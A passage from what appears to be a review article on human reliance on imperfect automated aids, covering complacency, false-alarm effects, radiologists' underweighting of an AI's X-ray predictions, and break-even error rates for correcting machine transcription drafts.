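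The same article describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a human-factors specialist, to replace the label by asking whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. In the rule for checking, a person who fails to see the risk underestimates *p* or *L*, while one who accepts it judges correctly that the loss would mostly be someone else's. Better information might fix the first problem but would not fix the second.

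Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to the critics in 2008. They defended three related concepts that had faced the same criticism: trust in automation, mental workload, and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers can measure these states through behaviour, bodily signs and people's own reports, aided by computer models. They also argued that the states are distinct from performance. For example, two captioners might produce equally accurate transcripts while one is at ease and the other is near their limit.

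This is a good answer to the charge that such concepts are untestable, but it only partly defends the concept of complacency. An experimenter can use eye tracking to record how often people look at a gauge, and so measure the lapse separately from the miss it is supposed to explain. The recording still doesn't show how often they *should* have looked, so Moray's objection remains unanswered. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to study what people do and spend less effort on inferring states of mind. They have since widened their criticism in *The ironies of human factors* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024), which traces the field's difficulties to the habit of treating people as components of work systems.

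### Errors that saving effort does not explain

Some of the evidence is hard to explain as a sensible saving of attention. The students in Skitka's study often followed wrong instructions that they could have checked almost at a glance. They estimated that nearly one instruction in five was wrong, so checking should have seemed worthwhile. It is even harder to explain why some operators look at the right gauge but fail to take in what it shows, because they make the effort to check and learn nothing from it.

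Almost any amount of checking is optimal for *some* level of effort and *some* loss, so a theorist who picks these values after seeing the results has a theory as hard to refute as the folk model. For example, a defender could say that the students had nothing to lose, since nobody crashes in a simulator. That may be true, but a similar explanation could be found for almost any result. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the effort and rewards beforehand, as the maze bonuses partly did.

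Overconfidence is a separate difficulty for this view. Someone who skips a check because errors are rare should be only as confident in the output as the aid's record warrants. If one output in twenty is wrong, they should be about 95% confident in an output they haven't checked, and should say so if asked. Supervisors of AI agents are sometimes nearly certain of work whose defects they have missed. The effort of checking can explain why people skip a check, but not why they are nearly certain of the unchecked work.

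## The view that people lose more by ignoring good aids

People can be overconfident in their own judgment as well as in a machine. An operator who overrules a correct aid makes an error that the aid would have prevented, and some researchers think people lose more this way than through complacency.

These losses are easy to overlook. Suppose a speaker says "two tablets". If the machine's draft has "ten" and the captioner leaves it in, anyone who compares the transcript with the draft can see where the mistake came from. If the draft correctly has "two" and the captioner changes it to "ten", the mistake looks like an ordinary human slip, and probably nobody will count it as a failure to use the aid.

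### Crying wolf

A common cause of disuse is the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people who have heard enough false alarms respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it. Designers often cause this by trying to be careful. They assume that a miss does more harm than a false alarm, so they set the aid to sound on weak evidence. In some systems that warn air traffic controllers of possible collisions, well over half of the alarms may be false, according to Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*.

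Ideally, false alarms would make people doubt only the alarms. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is holding back when there is none. On his analysis, compliance should depend only on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance only on the share of silences that are right.

People don't seem to separate the two like this. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting ball centred with a joystick while they watched a gauge for faults. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the safe range changed every 30 seconds. Some students had no aid and some had a perfect one. The rest had an aid that was wrong on 32 of 80 trials. Its errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for the other,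 and the experimenters told each group which kind to expect.

| Average response time to a fault | All faults | Faults for which the aid sounded |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect aid | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Aid with misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |
| Aid with false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |

Misses had the effects that Meyer's analysis predicts. Students whose aid missed faults kept looking at the gauge, so they tracked the ball worse than students with the perfect aid, but they answered its alarms just as fast. False alarms harmed performance more. Students whose aid gave false alarms responded slowly even to true ones, and they detected faults less accurately than students with no aid. They also tracked the ball worse than students with the perfect aid before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they were watching the gauge even though their aid never missed a fault.

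Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to think the whole aid is faulty. They also considered whether the students were checking the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm, but doubted it because the students responded slowly. Checking early still seems sensible, since the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and judging each alarm took some arithmetic.

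A later experiment gave evidence against the idea that false alarms are simply more noticeable. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students search blurred grids of digits for a 3, as a stand-in for screening luggage. A red or green cue came before every image, and the students learned after each image whether they had been right, so both kinds of error were equally visible. Making the green cues less accurate had no clear effect on how students treated the red ones. But when only 75% of red cues were right, students stopped relying on the green ones, which were still right 90% of the time. One explanation is that people fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so they stop trusting an all-clear first.

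False alarms are sometimes less harmful than misses. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots an alert for aircraft on a collision course while they did a tracking task. In one experiment, the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses per 80 aircraft; in another, it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. Pilots with the second alert complied with it less, but they judged the conflicts more accurately and tracked better. The researchers concluded that some extra false alarms are justified. However, more than half of the aircraft were on a collision course, so even the second alert was right 72% of the times it sounded, a rate few real alarms match.

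### What two judges could achieve together

To measure how much people lose by ignoring an aid, researchers need to know how well a person and a machine could do together. They usually start from sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), which is how well a judge can tell two kinds of case apart, regardless of how willing they are to raise an alarm. A judge who always says "problem" catches every problem but has a sensitivity of zero, because they give the same answer in both kinds of case.

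Suppose a judge's impression of each case is a number that varies from case to case but is higher on average for bad cases than for sound ones. Sensitivity is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of that variation. If bad and sound cases are equally common and the judge doesn't lean either way, a judge with a sensitivity of 1.5 is right about 77% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2.0 is right about 84% of the time.

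If two judges' errors are unrelated, the best possible sensitivity for the pair is the square root of the sum of their squared sensitivities. For a person at 1.5 and a machine at 2.0, that is

√(1.5² + 2.0²) = √6.25 = 2.5,

or about 89% correct. To reach it, multiply each judge's number by that judge's sensitivity and add the results. The gap between the averages becomes 1.5² + 2.0² = 6.25 and the standard deviation becomes 2.5, and 6.25 / 2.5 = 2.5. Getting the weights exactly right hardly matters in this example, since giving both judges equal weight would still achieve 2.47.

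A person loses more by ignoring the machine when the machine is the better of the two. A person who scores 1.5 and a machine that scores 2.0 could reach 2.5 together, so the person loses 1.0 by ignoring the machine. If their scores were swapped, the person would lose only 0.5.

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared people's performance with this benchmark. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The task was hard because the split was about 52 to 48. An aid gave its answer before each image appeared. It had a sensitivity of 3, and the experimenters told participants that it was right 93% of the time. After every image, participants learned whether their own answer had been correct.

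The aid raised people's sensitivity by 0.54 on average, but almost any sensible way of using it would have done better:

| Strategy | Sensitivity compared with what people achieved |
|---|---|
| Weight both judgements by their sensitivity | +1.00 |
| Weight both judgements equally | +0.92 |
| Use only the aid's answer, but adjust to it ideally | +0.69 |
| Let the better judge decide every case | +0.29 |
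| Flip a coin when person and aid disagree | −0.27 |

People were right on roughly 84% of images without the aid and 90% with it. Copying the aid without looking at the images would have made them right on 93%, and an ideal combination of their judgments and the aid's would have reached 96 or 97%. With the aid, people made about 10 errors per 100 images. Accepting every one of the aid's mistakes would explain only 7 of those, so at least 3 must have come from overruling the aid when it was right.

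When the aid said "orange", people needed less evidence to say "orange" themselves, but they seem to have lowered their standard only about half as much as they should have. In two of the experiments the aid also reported how strong its evidence was, but this made no clear difference, and neither did awarding points for accuracy. Bartlett and McCarley found that another model fitted about equally well. In that model, each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, which can be anywhere from none to all. Bartlett and McCarley thought this model less plausible because it implies that people share no common tendency.

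*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a conference abstract on the same kind of test, reports that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than people did with a machine, which suggests that people are not just bad at combining opinions. The luggage-style experiment also found disuse. With the better cues, students reached a sensitivity of 2.05 in their first aided block and 2.39 in their second, whereas obeying the cues would have given 3.03.

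### Aversion and appreciation

One reason people give a machine less weight than it deserves is that they have seen it make mistakes. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether their pay would depend on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human, either themselves or another participant. People who had first watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

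Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found nearly the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. Participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or how popular a song would become, and could revise them after receiving advice. They followed the advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. In the appreciation experiments, people had not seen the algorithm fail, and they were mostly comparing it with someone else's opinion. Their preference for it weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professional forecasters also gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. These findings suggest that people may underuse good aids at work. A captioner who corrects machine drafts every day, for example, is an expert who has seen the machine fail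 thousands of times and compares it with their own hearing.

### Radiologists and a machine that read X-rays better than most of them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test with experts, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The aid was CheXpert, an AI program trained on 224,316 X-rays, which gave a probability for each of several conditions. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history (such as the doctor's notes and laboratory results), or with both. The AI had no access to the history.

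Some radiologists read every patient in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings. Others read each patient first without the AI and then with it. The researchers could therefore see how each radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray changed. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so "accurate" here means agreeing with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

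The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its predictions with a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate and took about 4% longer. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%. Bonuses for accuracy had no clear effect.

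The average did not change because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when they indicated with confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, and hindered those who were already confident, correctly or not, that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. It uses *odds*, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. It also uses the AI's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common the AI's score is among patients with the condition than among those without it. If the two sources of evidence were unrelated, a perfect reasoner would multiply them. The model that best fitted the radiologists was instead roughly

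final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI's likelihood ratio)^0.26.

For a perfect reasoner, both exponents would be 1. The radiologists came close to this for their own opinion but gave the AI far too little weight.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, or odds of 0.25, and the AI gives a score that is nine times as common among patients who have it as among those who don't. If the AI's evidence is unrelated to the radiologist's, the odds should rise to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, a chance of 69%. In the model, they rise only to about 0.52, a chance of 34%.

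Underweighting can't explain the harm, however, because someone who only underweights the AI still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, and ends up better off than without it. The harm comes from a separate mistake. Radiologists treat the AI's score as independent of their own judgment when both are based on the same X-ray. Suppose the score is based entirely on a shadow that the radiologist has already seen and allowed for. The AI then adds no new information, and the right answer is still 20%, but the radiologist moves to 34% anyway.

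The data fit this account. The researchers worked out in which assessments a person who neglects the overlap should gain or lose from the AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI moved assessments 0.095 closer to the specialists' verdict in the 25% where the theory predicted a gain. It moved them 0.042 further away in the 23% where the theory predicted a loss, and 0.032 further away in the other 52%, where the theory makes no firm prediction. Weighted by frequency, these effects nearly cancel.

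Some caution is warranted because the researchers had not registered this way of fitting the model in advance, and the participants had seen only 50 example cases with the AI's output before they started. Radiologists who work with one system for years might learn where it overlaps with their own reading. Another remedy is to train the AI to concentrate on what the human isn't already looking at, even if that makes it less accurate on its own. This suggestion comes from an interview published by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy.

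### Doubting the machine or trusting oneself

A person can underuse an aid because they underrate it or because they overrate their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to separate these two causes in an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the AI was confident, people would have done better to follow it. They gave its predictions about the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgement, whereas the radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

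Telling people how accurate a machine is should help if they underrate it, but may do little if they already think it is accurate and simply trust their own judgment more. Even among the radiologists, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 replication with radiologists by Daniel Martin, in which those who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from AI. Experience and skill did not reliably predict who would gain.

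In the fact-checking experiment, at least 7.7% of people's wrong answers came from combining the evidence badly. Most of the errors could still have come from questions that were hard for everyone.

The same people put in less effort when the AI was confident, although this did little harm. So they checked less, as the complacency researchers would expect, but they also gave the AI too little influence over their answers.

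### The same person can do both

The main objection to treating disuse as the bigger problem is that people's trust in a machine varies from case to case. They may trust it too much in some cases and too little in others, and an average over all the cases can hide both mistakes.

An average over people can be just as misleading. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 students steered a simulated drone while an aid warned them of people in the drone's photographs. The aid was right 70% of the time when it raised an alarm and 84% of the time when it didn't. To check the photographs, students had to look away from the steering display. By the last quarter of the session, about three-quarters of the students were at one extreme or the other. Roughly 15 accepted more than 90% of alarms without checking, and about as many accepted fewer than 10%. The average was 54%, which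 wrongly suggests that most students trusted the aid moderately.

Students also treated alarms and silences differently. Only six accepted fewer than 10% of silences without checking, so at least nine of those who almost never accepted an alarm without checking were less strict when the aid was silent. Schuler and Yang call the low extreme "disuse", but a student who looks at the photographs after every alarm may be making good use of the aid as a signal of when to look.

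An employer who measured only average trust would not know how to advise these students, and advising the radiologists would be even harder. If the radiologist in the example above gave the AI full weight, the estimate would rise from 34% to 69% in every case. That would be correct when the AI had found something new, but when it had only seen the same shadow, the correct estimate would still be 20%.

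## The view that an aid pays only when correcting it costs less than doing the work

An operator who trusts an aid exactly as much as it deserves can still lose time finding and fixing its errors. The fourth view holds that this is the main problem with imperfect aids. Transcription is the best-studied case, partly because researchers can count the errors in a draft and time how long a person takes to correct it.

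### The break-even point

Suppose a captioner takes *s* seconds per word to type a recording from scratch. With a machine draft, they take *r* seconds per word to read it and check it against the sound, plus *c* seconds to fix each error. If a share *e* of the words is wrong, they spend

*r* + *c* × *e*

seconds per word. The draft saves time only if this is less than *s*, so the error rate has to be below the *break-even point*:

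(*s* − *r*) / *c*.

In an illustrative case where typing a word takes 1.5 seconds, checking one takes 0.9 and fixing an error takes 2.0, the break-even error rate is (1.5 − 0.9) / 2.0 = 30%. Fixing a word takes longer than typing one because the captioner has to stop, find the error and delete it.

This captioner needs 0.9 seconds per word to check even a perfect draft, so a better recogniser can never save them more than 40% of their time. If better editing software cut the time to fix an error from 2.0 seconds to 1.5, the break-even error rate would rise to 40%.

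A draft with an average error rate below the break-even point may still not help in every part of a recording. Suppose a recording is divided into segments of equal length. In 80% of them the speaker is clear and the draft has a 5% error rate. In the other 20%, people talk over each other and the error rate is 60%.

| Seconds per word | Clear segments | Bad segments | Whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|
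| Type everything from scratch | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct the draft throughout | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.22 |
| Correct the clear segments, type the rest | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

For a one-hour lecture of 9,000 words, the three methods take 3 hours 45 minutes, 3 hours 3 minutes and 2 hours 45 minutes. An employer who looked only at the totals would see that drafts save 42 minutes but might not notice that the captioner wastes 18 minutes on the bad segments. In a small test with Portuguese recordings, *What shall we do with an hour of data?* (2021) also found that very bad drafts took up most of the correction time.

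The third method needs software that can identify bad segments before anyone has checked them. Recognisers produce confidence scores that can help with this. *Transcribing Against Time* (2017) describes earlier work in which software combined these scores with estimates of how long each segment would take to correct, and used both to choose segments for a person to correct. Correction took 25% less time than when segments were chosen by confidence alone.

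### Where the 30% figure comes from

The break-even point in the example matches the main result of *The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency*, by Yashesh Gaur and colleagues. They recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and divided them into ten groups of 16. One group typed one-minute clips of TED talks from scratch. Each of the other nine groups corrected drafts with a different error rate, from 15% to 55%.

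The researchers made the drafts worse by narrowing the recogniser's search for likely word sequences, so the drafts contained mistakes that a real recogniser makes. They accepted a finished transcript only if its word error rate was below 10%, so workers couldn't save time by handing in a bad draft almost unchanged.

Correcting was faster than typing when the draft's error rate was below about 30%, and slower above it. The time rose until the error rate reached about 45%, then fell because more workers gave up on the draft. Above 50%, 42.5% of workers deleted large parts of the text and started again, compared with 7.1% of those whose drafts had error rates below 30%. The drafts that wasted the most time were therefore those with error rates near 45%, which slowed people down but which most people still kept.

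In a second study, Gaur and colleagues gave each of 16 people drafts of varying quality, and again found a threshold of about 30%.

### Why people keep bad drafts

Workers began giving up in large numbers only well after the draft had started to slow them down. One likely reason is that the loss is small at first. With the values above, correcting a draft with 35% errors takes 1.6 seconds per word, compared with 1.5 for typing from scratch. Hardly anyone would notice so small a difference, because they haven't typed the same recording themselves and don't know how fast they would have been.

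The opening of a draft is also a poor guide to the rest. If 40% of the words are wrong and the errors fall at random, someone who checks the first 20 words has a one-in-four chance of finding six or fewer errors, which would make the draft look worth keeping. Real errors tend to cluster around noise or an unfamiliar name, so the first few lines can be even more misleading.

To check those 20 words, a worker also has to listen to them. Fixing any one error seems quicker than retyping a whole passage. The workers' keystrokes suggest that many came slowly to the decision to retype. They first corrected words in place, then typed new text without removing the old, and finally deleted what was left of the draft.

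People in the second study were less willing to abandon a poor draft after they had seen good ones. Operators may therefore not learn to judge drafts well by experience, because working with a good recogniser may teach them to keep drafts they should delete.

### A threshold that moves

The break-even point depends on how fast a person types, how easily they can replay the sound and how accurate the result has to be. The formula gives no reason to expect a general rule, although the 30% figure is often quoted as one.

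Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces*, found a much higher one. Nine people, from skilled transcribers to crowd workers, transcribed short segments of TED talks that a recogniser had been unsure about. They typed some segments from scratch and edited a draft of others. For a third set they used a method called retyping, in which the draft appears above an empty box and the person has to type every word. (Some versions also coloured the doubtful words.)

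Editing was about twice as fast as typing from scratch, and became slower only when people had to change more than 67% of the words. Typing from scratch took an estimated 4.8 seconds per word, while editing took 1.8 seconds per word plus 3.9 for each word changed. By these estimates, the break-even point is 77%. The 67% figure came from a simpler version of the statistical model.

These typists were slow, so a draft could save them more time. They also left more mistakes. About 13% of words were still wrong after editing, too many to pass the accuracy test in the Mechanical Turk study. A person who overlooks an error spends no time fixing it, so careless correction can make an aid look efficient.

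| Method | Words still wrong |
|---|---|
| Machine draft, uncorrected | 17.6% |
| Typing from scratch | 21.2% |
| Editing the draft | 13.1% |
| Retyping with the draft in view | 14.4% |

People who typed from scratch were less accurate than the machine, mainly because the crowd workers struggled with these difficult segments. The draft was therefore useful for its accuracy as well as its speed. Editing and retyping were about equally accurate overall, but retyping was more accurate when more than 20 to 30% of the draft was wrong, probably because people who must type every word pay attention to every word. Between that level and 67%, editing is faster but retyping is more accurate, so an employer has to choose between speed and accuracy.

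Sperber and colleagues also cite a study in which professional stenographers said they would rather type from scratch once the error rate passed 25%. That is close to the Mechanical Turk threshold, so professionals may be better than crowd workers at telling when a draft is not worth fixing.

The threshold was lower in Iceland's parliament, where contractors type up the speeches and in-house editors then prepare them for publication. Fong, Borsky and colleagues (2018), in *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament*, replaced the typists' drafts with a recogniser's for 239 speeches. The editors took 1.52 seconds per word with the machine's drafts, compared with 1.32 for typed ones. The researchers estimated that editing took 1.08 seconds per word plus 1.9 for each error, so the break-even point was

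(1.32 − 1.08) / 1.9 = 12.6%.

The machine's drafts differed from the published text by 24% on average. (That includes changes an editor would have made to any transcript, such as tidying a speaker's grammar.)

Here *s* is the time an editor takes with a typist's draft, so at 12.6% the machine's draft takes the editor just as long. This comparison leaves out the typist's own hours. The parliament as a whole could easily save time by using the recogniser even while its editors work longer, so whether the aid saves time depends on whose time one counts. The editors did not seem to mind much, and rated only 11% of the drafts as bad.

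The number of errors was also only weakly correlated with editing time (0.33). Editors split speeches into paragraphs, looked up the bills that members mentioned and replayed unclear passages, and better speech recognition would save little time on most of this work. By one of the study's measures, even perfect drafts would have been only about 4% faster to edit than typed ones.

Knowing the speaker can raise the error rate at which correcting a machine draft stops saving time. *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora* (2022) describes a language-revival project in which machine help cut the work on a half-hour recording from 2.95 hours to 2.36. Drafts with 36% errors took the transcribers about as long to correct as better ones, perhaps because they had already spent nearly 40 hours correcting the same person's speech. In a different kind of test,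 described in *The Effects of Errors in Speech Transcription*, Bao, Ahmed and Stuerzlinger had people enter set phrases by voice. They found no significant slowdown when they added 33% errors, though participants' comments suggested that the choice of phrases may have been responsible.

The practical answer for a business is to measure its own break-even point. Miller, in *Human–machine collaboration in transcription*, describes doing this at Rev, where 72,000 transcribers correct machine drafts. Productivity there did not always rise when the word error rate fell, because transcribers also have to fix capitalization, punctuation and number formatting, which the word error rate does not count.

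### Correcting captions while someone is speaking

A live captioner can't take extra time to correct a bad draft, because the speaker keeps talking. Bad drafts therefore lead to delay, uncorrected errors and strain on the captioner. In an early trial reported in *Evaluation of Real-time Captioning by Machine Recognition with Human Support*, captions arrived 23 to 59 seconds late on average, and human correction accounted for at least 85% of the delay.

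Kuhn and colleagues had twenty groups of three untrained people correct a machine transcript of a ten-minute German science video as it played. The groups reduced the word error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%, and it made no clear difference whether they divided up the text, worked with staggered delays or all edited at once.

The video had 1,381 words, so each group removed a net total of about 43 errors, or one per person every 43 seconds. This was a lot of labour for a modest gain, but the gain may matter to readers. In the same study, 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people rated captions with 2 to 5% errors as clearly easier to understand than captions with 10 to 15%. They didn't see the corrected captions, so the study didn't directly measure how much the editing would have helped them.

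The editors reported a workload of 44 on a 100-point scale, compared with 13 for people who only watched the video. They also learned less, answering an average of four quiz questions correctly, while the viewers averaged 5.5. A student who volunteers to correct captions for a deaf classmate may therefore miss part of the lecture.

Leaving the errors in also does harm, partly to the speaker. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, showed people talks with accurate or faulty subtitles. Faulty subtitles lowered viewers' ratings of both the talk and the speaker, whatever the speaker's accent. Since speech recognisers make more errors with some accents, speakers with those accents are likely to suffer most.

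### Dictation in hospitals

Doctors who dictate into a patient's record face the same trade-off, and more can go wrong. In an experiment that Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera published in 2017, 35 emergency doctors completed some tasks in a hospital record system with a keyboard and mouse and others with speech recognition. A complex task might involve checking a blood glucose level, adding a diagnosis, ordering a test and writing a discharge note. These complex tasks took 18% longer with speech recognition. Across all tasks, doctors made 138 errors with speech recognition and 32 with keyboard and mouse, not counting typographical slips.

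The researchers suspected that a poor connection between the two programs was partly to blame. They identified 33 problems, changed the system to address them and ran the experiment again. In *Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition*, Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera (2018) report that simple tasks now took the same time by voice as by keyboard, but complex ones still took 17% longer by voice. The error counts hardly changed, at 137 by voice and 26 by keyboard.

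Of the 137 errors by voice, 98 still involved the software or the connection between the programs, compared with only one error by keyboard. The results are therefore weak evidence about dictating ordinary prose and provide little information about how often the recogniser misrecognised a word. They show that an aid can add kinds of error that the manual method hardly has, such as a spoken command that opens the wrong part of the record, which a word error rate would not count.

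Other studies have found savings. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (2026) reviews several in which speech recognition made medical paperwork faster, though it notes that most research has taken place in controlled settings. (Software that drafts a whole clinical note from a consultation changes the job more than dictation does.)

Hospitals can also have someone other than the doctor correct the errors. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) followed 217 notes that doctors had dictated. The recogniser's drafts had an error rate of 7.4%, which fell to 0.4% after professional transcriptionists edited them and to 0.3% after the doctors signed them. But 27% of the errors the transcriptionists left involved clinical information, compared with 16% in the drafts, perhaps because a wrong drug name is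 harder to spot than a stray "in".

### Suggestions while typing

People typing on a phone have to read the words it suggests to know whether they are useful. *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016), by Quinn and Zhai, compared keyboards that always showed suggestions, never showed them, or showed them only when they were likely to be right. When the keyboard offered suggestions more readily, people pressed fewer keys and liked it more, but typed more slowly on average.

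Reading and choosing word suggestions takes time. Li and Feit (2026), in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing*, cite evidence that picking a suggestion can take as long as three ordinary keystrokes, so accepting one to save two letters can be slower than typing them. Typists also check the list more often than they use it, and each unsuccessful check takes time. In a study of 170 people by Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze, word prediction saved an average of 3.43 characters per phrase but added about two seconds.

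More accurate suggestions don't always make typing faster. In *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption*, Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021) controlled how many keystrokes suggestions could save for 36 people. Only the most accurate suggestions made anyone faster, and only on phones and tablets. Even those didn't help on a computer keyboard, which is consistent with the formula, because typing there is already quick and *s* is small. Fast typists also used suggestions less than slow ones did, which seems sensible for the same reason.

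In Li and Feit's simulation, higher accuracy led the simulated typists to use suggestions more, but also to over-rely on them and fail more often. The best trade-off came when the suggestions were 60 to 70% accurate. That range would need testing on people before it could be a target for real keyboards, but the simulation shows how people's responses to a better aid can cancel part of the improvement.

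Suggestions can be useful even when they don't save time. Buschek, Zürn and Eib (2021) had 156 people write emails with up to six suggested phrases at a time. Multiple suggestions made writing less efficient, so the aid would fail if judged only by time, but they gave people ideas, and people writing in a second language benefited more.

### Correcting a translation

The formula also applies to machine translation, but all its terms are larger. A translator has to compose each sentence as well as type it, so a good draft can save more time than in transcription. Checking also takes longer, because the translator has to read two texts and compare their meanings. Someone who reads only the translation won't notice a missing "not" if the sentence still reads smoothly.

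Translating speech combines the two problems. In *Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition in Translation*, Tzoukermann and Miller note that translating speech takes at least two to three times as long as translating text, and they consider giving translators a machine transcript to work from. If the recogniser wrongly writes "ten tablets" and translation software translates that correctly into French, the translator can find the mistake only by listening to the audio.

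### When errors become rare

As of 2026, leading speech recognisers get about 5 or 6% of words wrong in clear recordings of English, even when the speakers have foreign accents. Error rates are still much higher with noise, overlapping voices or less common languages. But for a clear recording in a major language, the draft's error rate is now usually below even the Icelandic break-even point, so correcting the draft should be quicker than typing the transcript from scratch.

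As errors become rarer, however, each one takes longer to find. The captioner in the example spends 0.9 seconds checking each word, right or wrong, so the checking time per error is 0.9 / *e*.

| Draft's error rate | Errors in a 9,000-word lecture | Total time | Checking time per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 3 h 45 min | 3 seconds |
| 5% | 450 | 2 h 30 min | 18 seconds |
| 1% | 90 | 2 h 18 min | 90 seconds |
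| 0.1% | 9 | 2 h 15 min | 15 minutes |

The table assumes that the captioner catches every error. If they catch only half, the checking time per error found doubles.

Modern errors are also harder to see. Older recognisers often produced obvious nonsense, but newer ones are better at choosing words that fit the sentence, so their mistakes tend to be plausible. Some also insert whole phrases that nobody spoke, particularly during silences. A made-up sentence of ten words adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the word error rate of a 9,000-word lecture, but it could attribute a false statement to the speaker. The captioner can catch it only by listening to the pauses as well as the speech.

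If fluent errors make the captioner play the recording one extra time, that adds 0.4 seconds per word at an ordinary speaking pace. This raises *r* from 0.9 seconds to 1.3 and lowers the break-even point from 30% to 10%. A draft with 5% errors now takes 1.4 seconds per word, only 0.1 less than typing from scratch. Most of the time a good recogniser seems to save would then come from skipping the extra replay.

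## Must the pair beat the person alone or the machine alone?

Suppose a person working alone is right in 80% of cases, a machine alone in 95%, and the two together in 88%. With the aid, the person makes 12 errors per 100 cases instead of 20, but the machine alone would make only 5. A researcher would therefore call the pair a success compared with the person alone but a failure compared with the machine alone.

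Much of the disagreement about imperfect aids comes from what the pair is compared with. The break-even point in transcription is based on a comparison with a person typing from scratch. Researchers who worry that people ignore aids usually compare the pair with the machine alone, or with the best possible combination of the two. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats beating the unaided person as the minimum. It also asks why, legal and ethical reasons aside, people should be involved at all if they could do better by accepting all of the machine's advice.

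### How reliable an aid has to be to help

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) looked for the reliability at which an aid stops harming people's performance and starts improving it. They collected 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. They counted 20 source studies, while Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), who describe the method in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, counted 16. Everyone in these studies could see the raw information behind the aid's advice and knew the aid could be wrong. Wickens and Dixon generally scored a comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63 to 77%.

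Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using effect sizes instead of these scores, with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the interval ran from 39 to 72%. Only two studies found any harm, and without them there would have been no crossing point to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

Reliability is also confounded with workload in these data. In 19 of the 34 comparisons people had only one task, and the aid helped in all 19. In all nine comparisons where the aid did harm, people were doing several tasks at once, as they were in every comparison with an aid less than 67% reliable. These studies therefore can't show whether a 60% reliable aid would harm someone doing only one task.

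Workload should matter because busy people check less, so the pair's performance should follow the aid's more closely. Wickens and Dixon found that reliability made more difference when workload was high. In the gauge-watching experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose aids were 60% reliable did worse on average at both of their tasks than unaided students, so they would have done better to ignore the aid. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on such an aid anyway, so the threshold partly reflects people's habits.

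Some fairly unreliable aids helped people who had a single task. Galster and colleagues (2001) found a large benefit in a visual search task from an aid that was 67% reliable. Lehto and colleagues (2000) found one for drivers using an aid that was 71% reliable, although 44% of its alarms were false. St. John and Manes (2002) found that people did better on a search task with an aid that was 75% reliable, even though only 23% of its alarms were true. An aid like this can show people where to look first, and they can then check whether it was right.

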